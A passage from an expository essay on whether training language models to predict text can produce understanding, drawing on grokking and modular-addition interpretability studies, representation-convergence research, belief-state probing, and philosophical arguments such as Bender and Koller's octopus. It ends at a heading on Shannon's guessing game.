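Pope concludes that we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration, if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary outcome and AI development lacks that mechanism. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope's standard may be too strict, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who predicts that next-token training will produce understanding because evolution did, since that prediction depends on the two processes being alike in the relevant ways. A case can still be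 a counterexample to a general premise without sharing a mechanism with AI training, as long as the premise is false in that case.

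## Why one training objective can produce different internal mechanisms

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so any two mechanisms that give the same outputs on the training data get the same loss.

### Tables and rules

Ned Block's lookup machine is the extreme case. Block imagined that a "very large and clever team" had filled its table in advance with a good reply to anything a questioner might type. The machine's replies would score as well as an intelligent adult's, but Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent.

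No real language model could work this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of just 20 tokens, and the table would need an entry for each. Meta's largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 30 per weight, so it couldn't even store all its training text word for word.

A model could store a great deal of its training data, so a good score on that data can come from memory alone. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned labels that researchers had assigned at random to millions of examples. There was no rule to find, so the networks must have memorised the labels.

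New examples usually reveal when a model is using a lookup table, because the table has no entries for them. But two mechanisms can also agree on every possible input, and then no score based on outputs can distinguish them. For example, a network could multiply its input by one weight and then multiply the result by another. If its task is to multiply by 6, the weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 100 and 0.06. The output is correct in each case, but the intermediate value, which is the network's internal activity, is different.

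Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the general case for networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no other operations. If a matrix Q has an inverse, Q⁻¹, that undoes its effect, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. This changes the internal activity but not the output, since the second layer undoes what Q did. Braun and colleagues chose weights with which a network places items correctly in a hierarchy while its internal activity for those items forms the shape of an elephant. They constructed this solution to show that it exists, which leaves open whether ordinary training leads to such different mechanisms.

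### How a network stopped memorising and started adding

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. One way to learn it is to memorise the answers to all 144 pairs of hours. Another is to turn each number into an angle, at 30° an hour, and add the angles. Then 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°, which makes 390°. That is a full turn of 360° plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The second method also works for pairs the learner has not seen.

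Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The model received two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the next token, which was their sum. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

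When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it was rotating angles. It represented each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, and combined them using two school identities:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

For 300° and 90° these give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then gave each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one step round the circle. On the 12-hour clock, with 10 and 3 as inputs, the right answer is 1, and it gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The gap of 0.13 between the right answer and its neighbours is small, and it would be far smaller with 113 hours. The network widened the gap by using five circles with different step sizes and adding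 up the scores, so that only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

Interventions confirmed this account. Deleting any one of the five circles' contributions to the output greatly increased the loss, whereas deleting almost everything else lowered it by 70%. This network understood modular addition in the working sense of the word, because it represented how the numbers wrap around and used that to answer new cases.

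Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contributions at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't depend on the circles, because it was answering from memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them raised the loss more and more. The network was replacing one mechanism with another, yet its ordinary loss stayed flat throughout that period on both the training pairs and the unseen ones. The leap in accuracy came only afterwards, as the network shed the memorised answers.

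### The Clock and the Pizza

Even a network that learns a general method may not learn the one we expect. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to do addition on a clock with 59 hours. Some used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, rotating angles as Nanda's did. Others used a method nobody had described before, the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 6 and 7, 5 and 8, and 3 and 10 add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre of the circle. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, unless the midpoint is the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which thin pair of opposite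 pizza slices it is in.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$
$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the right answer, the part that the formulas share equals 1, so the Clock score is always 1 while the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a single 12-hour circle, the scores for the right answer are:

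| Inputs | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on the last pair because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network could still get every answer right, because no two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, and because it used several circles, so a pair far apart on one could be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of these networks, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

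The two kinds of network don't give exactly the same probabilities, so their losses can differ a little, but someone who saw only their answers could not tell them apart. These two algorithms are also not the only possibilities. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. They left the other arrangements, which included lines and three-dimensional curves, largely unexplained.

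How different the mechanisms are depends on how closely we look. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, also learned to add by rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks which differ in detail share a more abstract method. For the question of understanding, the difference between the Clock and the Pizza matters far less than the difference between either of them and a memorised table, because the Clock and the Pizza both use the circular structure of the problem.

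All these networks are tiny and learned a single task with an exact answer. They prove that one objective can lead to different mechanisms, but we can't infer from them which mechanisms a large language model uses, even for ordinary addition.

### One skull, two networks

Mechanisms may also differ in how orderly they are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. Each small network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the whole picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture.

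Kumar and colleagues took the architecture of a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly. The two networks were very different internally. In the original, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The retrained network was a patchwork that became symmetric only at the output. When the researchers varied individual weights, some in the original changed the width of the mouth or made the skull wink, while all those they varied in the retrained network only distorted the picture.

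Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect it makes a network worse at generalising and learning new things.

The experiment doesn't test generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, because the picture already covers every possible input. The difference shows up only when somebody changes the weights. The comparison also changed several things at once. In Picbreeder, people guided the search, they had no fixed target, and the networks grew more complex along the way. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which of these mattered. They also say that a network trained on many skulls, rather than one, might learn the symmetry on its own.

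Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. They conclude that it used different procedures to add stationery and birds, but a single procedure that sometimes received a wrong number could also have made this mistake. GPT-4 gets the birds right, and they accept that this doesn't show whether its internals are any better organized.

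### What does choose the mechanism

When an objective allows several mechanisms, the architecture can help determine which one a model learns. Transformers use attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others. The Clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to full and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, whose other layers are more powerful, the switch occurred at a higher attention strength.

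The amount of data also matters. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough pairs, the long delay disappeared and the networks improved on new pairs and training pairs together.

Developers also use regularisation, which favours some solutions over others. A common form is weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. In the network that multiplies by 6, weights of 1 and 6 have squares that add up to 37, while 2 and 3 give 13. The smallest possible total is 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6, so preferring the smallest total leaves only those two solutions. Similarly, Braun and colleagues prove that if the weights in their larger networks are as small as the task allows, the data determine how similar the network's internal activity is for any two items. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also narrows the choice, but requiring it to tolerate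 noise in its inputs does not.

Weight decay probably also explains why Nanda's network stopped relying on memory, because rotation can do the same task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, Nanda's networks never made the change. But *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) points to other experiments in which networks grokked without it.

Their own method adds a second network that tries to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewards the first for being easy to compress. It made the internals of a network that draws a butterfly visibly more regular, while the picture stayed almost the same. On modular division, it cut the typical number of training steps before grokking by a factor of about 12, compared with weight decay alone. So developers can change a network's mechanism considerably without changing what they train it to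 output.

The order in which a network learns things may also affect its internal mechanisms. Among the skull's Picbreeder ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later versions could build on it. Gradient descent instead trained its network on the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues worry that a language model, which is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, may develop a separate, makeshift version of arithmetic for calculus. This is a conjecture, and they doubt that anyone could work out the right order for teaching everything.

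Many researchers also think that networks tend towards simple solutions, but "simple" can mean several things. Matching a verb to the nearest noun is a simpler rule to state than matching it to the subject, yet the models that Ahuja and colleagues trained on ambiguous sentences learned to use the subject. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), however, argues that orderly representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem, so present methods will mostly miss them. Even if networks do tend towards simple solutions, those solutions may not be orderly in a way that a person would recognise.

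### Do large models end up alike anyway?

The variety of possible mechanisms may not matter much in practice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are becoming more alike inside, even when they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. As language models and image models get larger, they increasingly place the same items close together and the same items far apart. For example, a model trained on text and a model trained on photographs might both place a sparrow nearer to a pigeon than to a tractor. The paper proposes that all these networks are heading towards the same statistical model of reality. If this is right, training at scale leads to only a small part of the vast range of possible mechanisms.

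Later work has weakened the evidence that networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that widely used measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have no more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that the link between better performance and greater similarity also appears only when researchers measure shared neighbours.

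Agreement about neighbours is still a real finding that needs explaining. One possible explanation is that the models are converging on reality. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three kinds of data and finds that the others move towards the language models, which suggests that they may instead be converging on the way language organises experience. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of similarity can't settle what a representation is about. As in the frog example, two frogs with identical brain states would agree perfectly, but we still wouldn't know whether those states represent flies or the broader category "fly or bee".

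Models may also share representations but use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to language models from eight families and scored the similarity of the models' internal activity from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), which is odd if similarity comes from an accurate grasp of reality. Four base models showed the same pattern even more strongly, so post-training didn't cause it.

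Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They offer this explanation only after the fact, and the variety of methods that Zhong and colleagues found for modular addition is some evidence against it.

Usama and Chang also report that a probe trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly, and that deleting the information the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This small effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was right 66% of the time, when always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little information to delete. Information that predicts a correct answer also need not help produce it. Untrained networks with random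 weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612 in the same comparison, which is more worrying for the convergence hypothesis. Much of the similarity may come from the architecture, or the measure may be a poor guide to what networks have learned.

Usama and Chang conclude that their results limit the hypothesis without refuting it, which seems right. Large models have something in common, but not enough for us to assume that they all reach their answers in the same way. Models that differ only in their random starting point may not even make the same predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) finds that such models come to make similar predictions for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for other tokens may end up further apart than before training.

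### What each side can infer

The fact that a network learned to predict tokens doesn't show that it relies on shallow associations. Nanda's network had the same task when it recalled memorised answers and when it calculated answers by rotating angles. For the same reason, a low training loss doesn't show that a network has grasped the structure of its subject.

A low loss on new text is better evidence than a low training loss because it rules out mechanisms that work only on the training passages, but it doesn't rule out heuristics that also work on the new text.

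Even when one objective permits several mechanisms, they may not be equally likely. Zhong and colleagues could often predict from a network's width and attention strength whether it would use the Clock or the Pizza. Either side could try to show that a transformer trained on trillions of varied tokens probably will, or probably won't, learn the structure of chemistry. That argument would have to draw on the architecture, the data and the training process, and its conclusion might not hold for chess.

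## The argument that predicting text well requires modelling its causes

The loss does not determine which mechanism a network learns, so anyone who expects next-token prediction to produce understanding needs a reason based on the text itself. The usual reason is that something in the world produced the text, and a model can predict the text very well only by working out what that was. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of this argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...".

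Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might at best match human performance. Sutskever replied that people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model could deduce these from what they write. He said the model might then extrapolate to what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would say.

### A culprit, a professor and a missing point

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel. After hundreds of pages of clues, the detective gathers the suspects and announces who committed the murder, and the next token is the murderer's name. Grammar rules out most words that aren't names, and knowing how often each character has appeared helps a little. But to give the right name a high probability, a predictor seems to need something like a solution to the case.

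Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives the example of a geometry textbook proof with one token missing. From the surrounding paragraph, a mathematician can tell that the missing symbol almost certainly names a point, but not which one. Someone who knows some geometry and reads the previous page can be nearly certain which point it is. Williamson offers the example as a challenge to the stochastic parrot view, and concludes that a system that is very good at predicting tokens "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

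But a predictor that had memorised the textbook would also get the point right. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example where memorisation isn't enough. A physics student asks a professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence, then gives an answer that has never appeared in print. To predict that answer accurately, an AI would have to predict the professor's silent thoughts, which means predicting how he will understand the question, what he knows and how he will apply it. The article concludes that an AI that could do this must be able to reason about new problems in physics at least as well as he can.

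Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist writing the results section of a paper can copy the numbers from her instruments. A predictor that has only the earlier sections would have to infer how the experiment turned out. Predicting text can therefore require more ability than its writers had.

### The premises and the formula

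The argument behind these examples has four premises:

1. Text depends on latent causes, which are unobserved facts or processes that helped to produce it, such as a professor's beliefs.
2. The best possible predictor tracks how probable each cause is, given the text so far.
3. Training produces a network that is close to the best possible predictor.
4. Tracking the probabilities of the causes amounts to modelling them.

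If all four are true, trained networks model the causes of text.

The second premise comes from a standard formula in probability theory. If c stands for a possible cause, then

$$p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)=\sum_c p(c\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)\;p(w_{t+1}\mid c,w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

The correct probability for the next token is a sum over the possible causes of the text. Each term multiplies the probability of a cause, given the text so far, by the probability of the token if that cause is the real one. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calls this by its usual name, Bayesian model averaging. Each new token changes the probabilities of the causes by Bayes' rule, raising them for causes that made the token likely and lowering them for the others.

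The formula supports the argument less than it seems to. It holds for any list of mutually exclusive causes that covers every possibility, even if those causes are irrelevant, such as whether the author was left-handed. A predictor could also arrive at the number on the left side without calculating anything on the right.

The third premise also needs support. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) notes that a model's predictions converge on the true probabilities if it has enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and proper optimisation. Whether real training comes close enough depends partly on how much of the loss comes from tokens like the murderer's name. The other premises are easier to examine when we can calculate the best possible predictions exactly.

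### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, flips it many times, and writes down H or T after each flip. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. The reader sees only the letters, so the choice of coin is a latent cause.

Before the first flip, each coin has a probability of 0.5, and so does heads. Then two heads come up. The first coin produces two heads with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Bayes' rule gives

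$$p(\text{first coin}\mid HH)=\frac{0.5\times0.81}{0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.01}=0.988$$

and the formula for the next flip gives

$$p(H\mid HH)=0.988\times0.9+0.012\times0.1=0.890$$

The answer is slightly below 0.9 because the second coin could still have produced both heads.

Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 9, and every tail divides them by 9. A head and a tail therefore cancel out, in whatever order they come. The number of heads minus the number of tails is all that matters:

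| Heads minus tails | Probability of the first coin | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| −1 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

A simple program could make predictions without the middle column by keeping a running count of heads minus tails and looking up the corresponding value in the last column, extended to as many rows as it needs. Its predictions, and therefore its loss, would be identical to those of an observer who reasons about the two coins.

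### Does the table model the coin?

There is a good case that it does. The count contains all the information the flips provide about which coin is in use, and multiplying it by the logarithm of 9 gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first coin. The program also uses the count to produce its output, so the count meets both conditions for an internal representation. Any program that predicts perfectly has to distinguish the same situations, because each value of the count leads to a different prediction. The second premise is therefore true in this example. The best predictor tracks the probability of each coin, even if its programmers had never heard of the coins.

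We can also use the table to predict flips further ahead. After two heads, the probability that the next two flips are both heads is 0.890 × 0.899 = 0.800, the same result we get by reasoning about the coins.

But suppose somebody swaps the coin for the other one after two heads. An observer who represents the coins can exchange their probabilities and give heads a probability of 0.110, while the program still gives 0.890. A programmer could fix this by reversing the sign of the count at each swap, but nothing in the table indicates that a swap calls for this. By the working definition, the program represents some of the structure behind the flips but understands less than the observer, because it can't use that structure in this unfamiliar case.

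The fourth premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. Even a perfect predictor of one process may fail when the process changes. A defender can reply that natural text contains many such changes. If the training sequences sometimes included the word "swap", followed by flips of the other coin, a program that ignored the word would predict badly. What a good predictor has to represent depends on how varied its text is, and people write about swaps, accidents, repairs and what might have happened instead.

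### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a trained network represents the probabilities of hidden causes in this way. They generated their training data with hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it produces a token and either stays in the same state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. Because the researchers knew these probabilities, they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after any sequence of tokens.

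Their main process had three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. The ideal observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. A corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. When the researchers drew the beliefs for all possible sequences, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. If the network represented these beliefs, its activity should contain the same pattern.

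The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next token, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then recorded the 64 numbers that make up its final-layer activity and fitted a linear probe, which is the linear function of those numbers that best matched the ideal beliefs. The resulting picture closely resembled the predicted fractal.

A flexible enough probe might produce such a picture from almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the fractal disappeared and all the points collapsed to the centre. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

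A second process repeatedly generates two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Different beliefs about this process often lead to the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues describe a simpler process that shows why the difference still matters. It repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins in the middle and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or 1 comes next. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal probabilities for the next digit, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and uncertain in the second.

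The network that learned the second process kept distinctions of this kind. For each pair of situations, the researchers measured how far apart the network's representations were. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The network therefore represented more about the hidden process than the next prediction required. The researchers could recover the beliefs well only by combining activity from all layers. They suggest that the network may discard distinctions by the final layer if the next token doesn't depend on them.

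This process also illustrates Yudkowsky's point that predicting something can be harder than producing it. The process has five hidden states, but an observer trying to predict it can be in 36 different states of belief.

This result is evidence about what training tends to produce, rather than about what a low loss requires. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that a recurrent network must store everything about the past that matters for the future if it is to predict as well as possible. A transformer, unlike a recurrent network, can look back at earlier tokens, and they say the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". One researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear way.

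The evidence also comes from probes, and the researchers did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or updates them by Bayes' rule. In both processes, though, the beliefs became easier to recover as the loss fell. Chedid draws a related distinction between a predictor whose internal summary of the text has lost relevant information and one that uses that information badly when turning the summary into probabilities. A successful probe is evidence against the first problem but not the second.

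Natural text is also far more complicated than these processes, which had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while modern language models have more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that a complete set of beliefs about the causes of natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them. Nobody knows what it would keep, and researchers couldn't calculate the ideal beliefs to compare with the network's.

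Goldstein and Levinstein cite the experiment as evidence that language models can form sophisticated hypotheses about hidden causes from text alone. The experiment shows that next-token training can lead a network to represent states it has never observed, at least in a tiny domain. Their claim goes too far if they mean it to apply to large models and the real world.

### Causes that the text cannot distinguish

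Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate sequences with exactly the same probabilities. For example, a machine with no coins in it could keep a count of heads minus tails and print H with the probability in the last column of the table. Its sequences would have the same probabilities as those from the two coins, so no one could tell from any amount of text whether there had ever been a coin. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the simplest hidden process that would generate the data, which may not be the one that did.

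Premise 1 is still true, because text depends on its causes. But the best predictor needs to distinguish between causes only when they affect the text differently. *I Predict Therefore I Am* allows for this limit by asking whether we can recover latent variables uniquely "up to an equivalence class", meaning a set of alternatives that count as the same.

The possible causes of ordinary text are usually less strange than a machine that imitates coins. A guest may have written a hotel review, or someone who has never been there may have written it for money. If both would have used the same words, a reader can't tell from the review who wrote it. Other text may help, such as guests' complaints about a broken lift that the review also mentions. Causes that affect many kinds of text are the easiest to identify. The Moon affects tide tables, reports of eclipses and astronauts' memoirs, and it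 would be hard to find another cause that explained all three.

Even so, the most direct cause of a text is usually a person, and the best predictor has to follow what that person thinks. The murder in the detective novel is invented, and the novel's last word depends on the author's plan, so a good predictor should consider the author's habits and the conventions of the genre as well as the clues. The argument supports modelling writers at least as strongly as it supports modelling the things they write about.

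Text can also mislead a perfect predictor. Corielli (2026) shows this in *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, using a process that is sometimes deterministic and sometimes random. Suppose that half of all sequences consist entirely of heads, and the other half come from a fair coin. After three heads in a row, the probability of an all-heads sequence is 8/9, so the best predictor gives heads a probability of 0.944 on the next flip. If the sequence comes from the fair coin, the right figure is 0.5. The entropy of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty, is then 0.31 bits when it should be 1 bit. Corielli calls this difference a sufficiency gap. Better training wouldn't remove it, because the flips seen so far don't contain the information needed to tell which process produced them.

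Information from outside the text can help, such as a witness's report of which kind of sequence it is. In Corielli's analysis, a report that contradicts the text makes the other kind the more likely of the two only if the witness's reliability exceeds the probability of the wrong kind based on the text alone. Here, the witness must be right more than 8/9 of the time. If a witness who is right 95% of the time reports a fair coin, the probability of heads on the next flip falls from 0.944 to 0.648. Only a perfectly reliable witness would bring it down to the correct value of 0.5. The same reasoning applies when a product gives a model search results, and the model must also have learned to use them.

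### The octopus and the catapult

Bender and Koller's claim that language models can't learn meaning from text is in effect a much stronger version of this objection. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions they express.

Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein retell. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how conversations about trees tend to go and can imitate either person well. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. According to the sceptic, the octopus won't understand what the catapult is or be able to predict how it works, because it has never had access to anything on the islands except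 words.

A defender of the causes argument can reply that what a speaker intends to communicate is one of the hidden causes of text. "Can you pass the salt?" may be a request or a question about someone's injured arm, and the next line of dialogue depends on which it is. Inferring the speaker's intention would therefore help a model predict that line.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view on whether the octopus represents the catapult. They think the octopus carries information about the catapult, in that it can predict who will say what, but they find it unclear whether it has an internal representation that influences those predictions. Their main reply is that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses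 about the world.

The octopus has also had little to learn from, having heard only two people who mostly made small talk. If it had read thousands of books about levers, ropes and falling objects, it could say a good deal about a new catapult, and so could a person who had never seen one. Language models are more like that well-read octopus, since they learn from trillions of words.

More text would not solve every problem, though. In a mirror-image copy of our world, people would use "right" for the hand that most of them write with, which would be on the side we call left, but their books would contain the same words as ours. A system that had only the books could learn everything about how left and right relate to each other and to hearts, steering wheels and handwriting, but it could not tell which side was which. Goldstein and Levinstein make the point more generally, saying that several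 different networks of physical properties could have the same structure. Even with this limit, the octopus might understand a lot about catapults by the working definition.

Goldstein and Levinstein also note that models that process both images and text use essentially the same architecture, so even a successful argument about the octopus would apply only to systems that learn from text alone. In 2021, Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that it was far from obvious that such systems could ever understand language, but they knew of no definitive reason to rule it out.

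### What a learner can recover from equations

Bender and Koller also applied their argument to programming languages, claiming that source code contains no information about how a computer should execute it. Critics pointed to the tests that programmers write. For example, a program may set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers usually expect their assertions to be true, so a learner who saw enough of them might work out what the rest of the code does.

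Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined how much meaning a learner could acquire from text alone under very generous conditions. Their hypothetical learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and find out whether the expressions have the same value in that context. By their definition, it understands the language if it can represent every expression in a way that shows which expressions are equal in which contexts.

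The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as 2 + 6, and uses that string's position in the order to represent the sum. If it does the same for 4 + 4, it stops at the same string, so the two sums get the same representation.

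In most languages, though, the same expression can have different values in different places. In a Python program, x can be 3 in one place and 5 in another, and in English "she" can refer to different people. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages to show that this variation can prevent a learner from finding the correct representation. Each language has a fixed value M, which is either a whole number or infinity, and its programs check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries every n up to a million and finds that each is less than M. Then M could be infinite or a million and one. However many numbers the learner tries, it cannot establish that M is infinite, so no procedure can find the correct representation in every language of the family.

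The proof shows that even unlimited access to this kind of evidence doesn't always reveal what an expression means. This limit matters less for prediction, because a learner that guessed M was enormous would be right about almost every program it was likely to see. A person who could only run the same checks couldn't work out M either. Real text also contains more than assertions of equality. For example, a manual might state that M is infinite. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, but they expect its complexity to make it, if anything, harder to understand than code.

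In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved a more favourable result. They showed that a perfect predictor can be used to work out which sentences follow logically from which others, provided that the people who wrote its training text followed certain rules of cooperative conversation. Cooperative writers tend not to add a sentence that already follows from what they have said, so the probability of one sentence after another is evidence about what both mean. Real writers often repeat themselves, so the proof's assumption about them does not always hold.

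## How much of the training loss depends on deep knowledge

The argument from causes assumes that training brings a network close to ideal prediction. But a network can be close on average and still do badly on tokens like the murderer's name in Sutskever's detective novel example, because such tokens are rare.

Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has ten suspects. A predictor that can't solve the case gives each of them a probability of 0.1, so the murderer's name costs it log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A predictor that has solved the case pays almost nothing. Averaged over the book, the saving is

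$$\frac{\log_2 10}{100{,}000}\approx 0.000033\ \text{bits per token}$$

The total loss is a few bits per token. If it is 2 bits, solving the murder removes less than 0.002% of it. A developer comparing the two predictors by average loss would see no difference unless the figures had at least five decimal places.

### Small savings that recur

One reply is that a model can learn the skill needed to solve murders from many other tokens, because keeping track of what each character knows and wants also helps it predict evasive answers, misunderstandings and jokes. Suppose this skill saves half a bit at one token in every 200. The average saving is then 0.0025 bits per token, about 75 times the saving from the murderer's name. Over a trillion tokens of such text, the total is 2.5 billion bits. These figures are invented, but they show why the value of a skill depends on how often it helps across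 all the training text.

The saving is still only about a thousandth of a 2-bit loss. Training can achieve savings this small, since it favours any change that lowers the loss. But the signal is weak compared with the noise from the rest of the text, and in a network of limited size, using the weights for something else may lower the loss more.

The other reply is that once a network has learned easy regularities such as spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can improve further only by learning something harder. This reply depends on how much of the loss each kind of knowledge accounts for, which researchers have been trying to measure since before modern language models existed.

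### Shannon's guessing game

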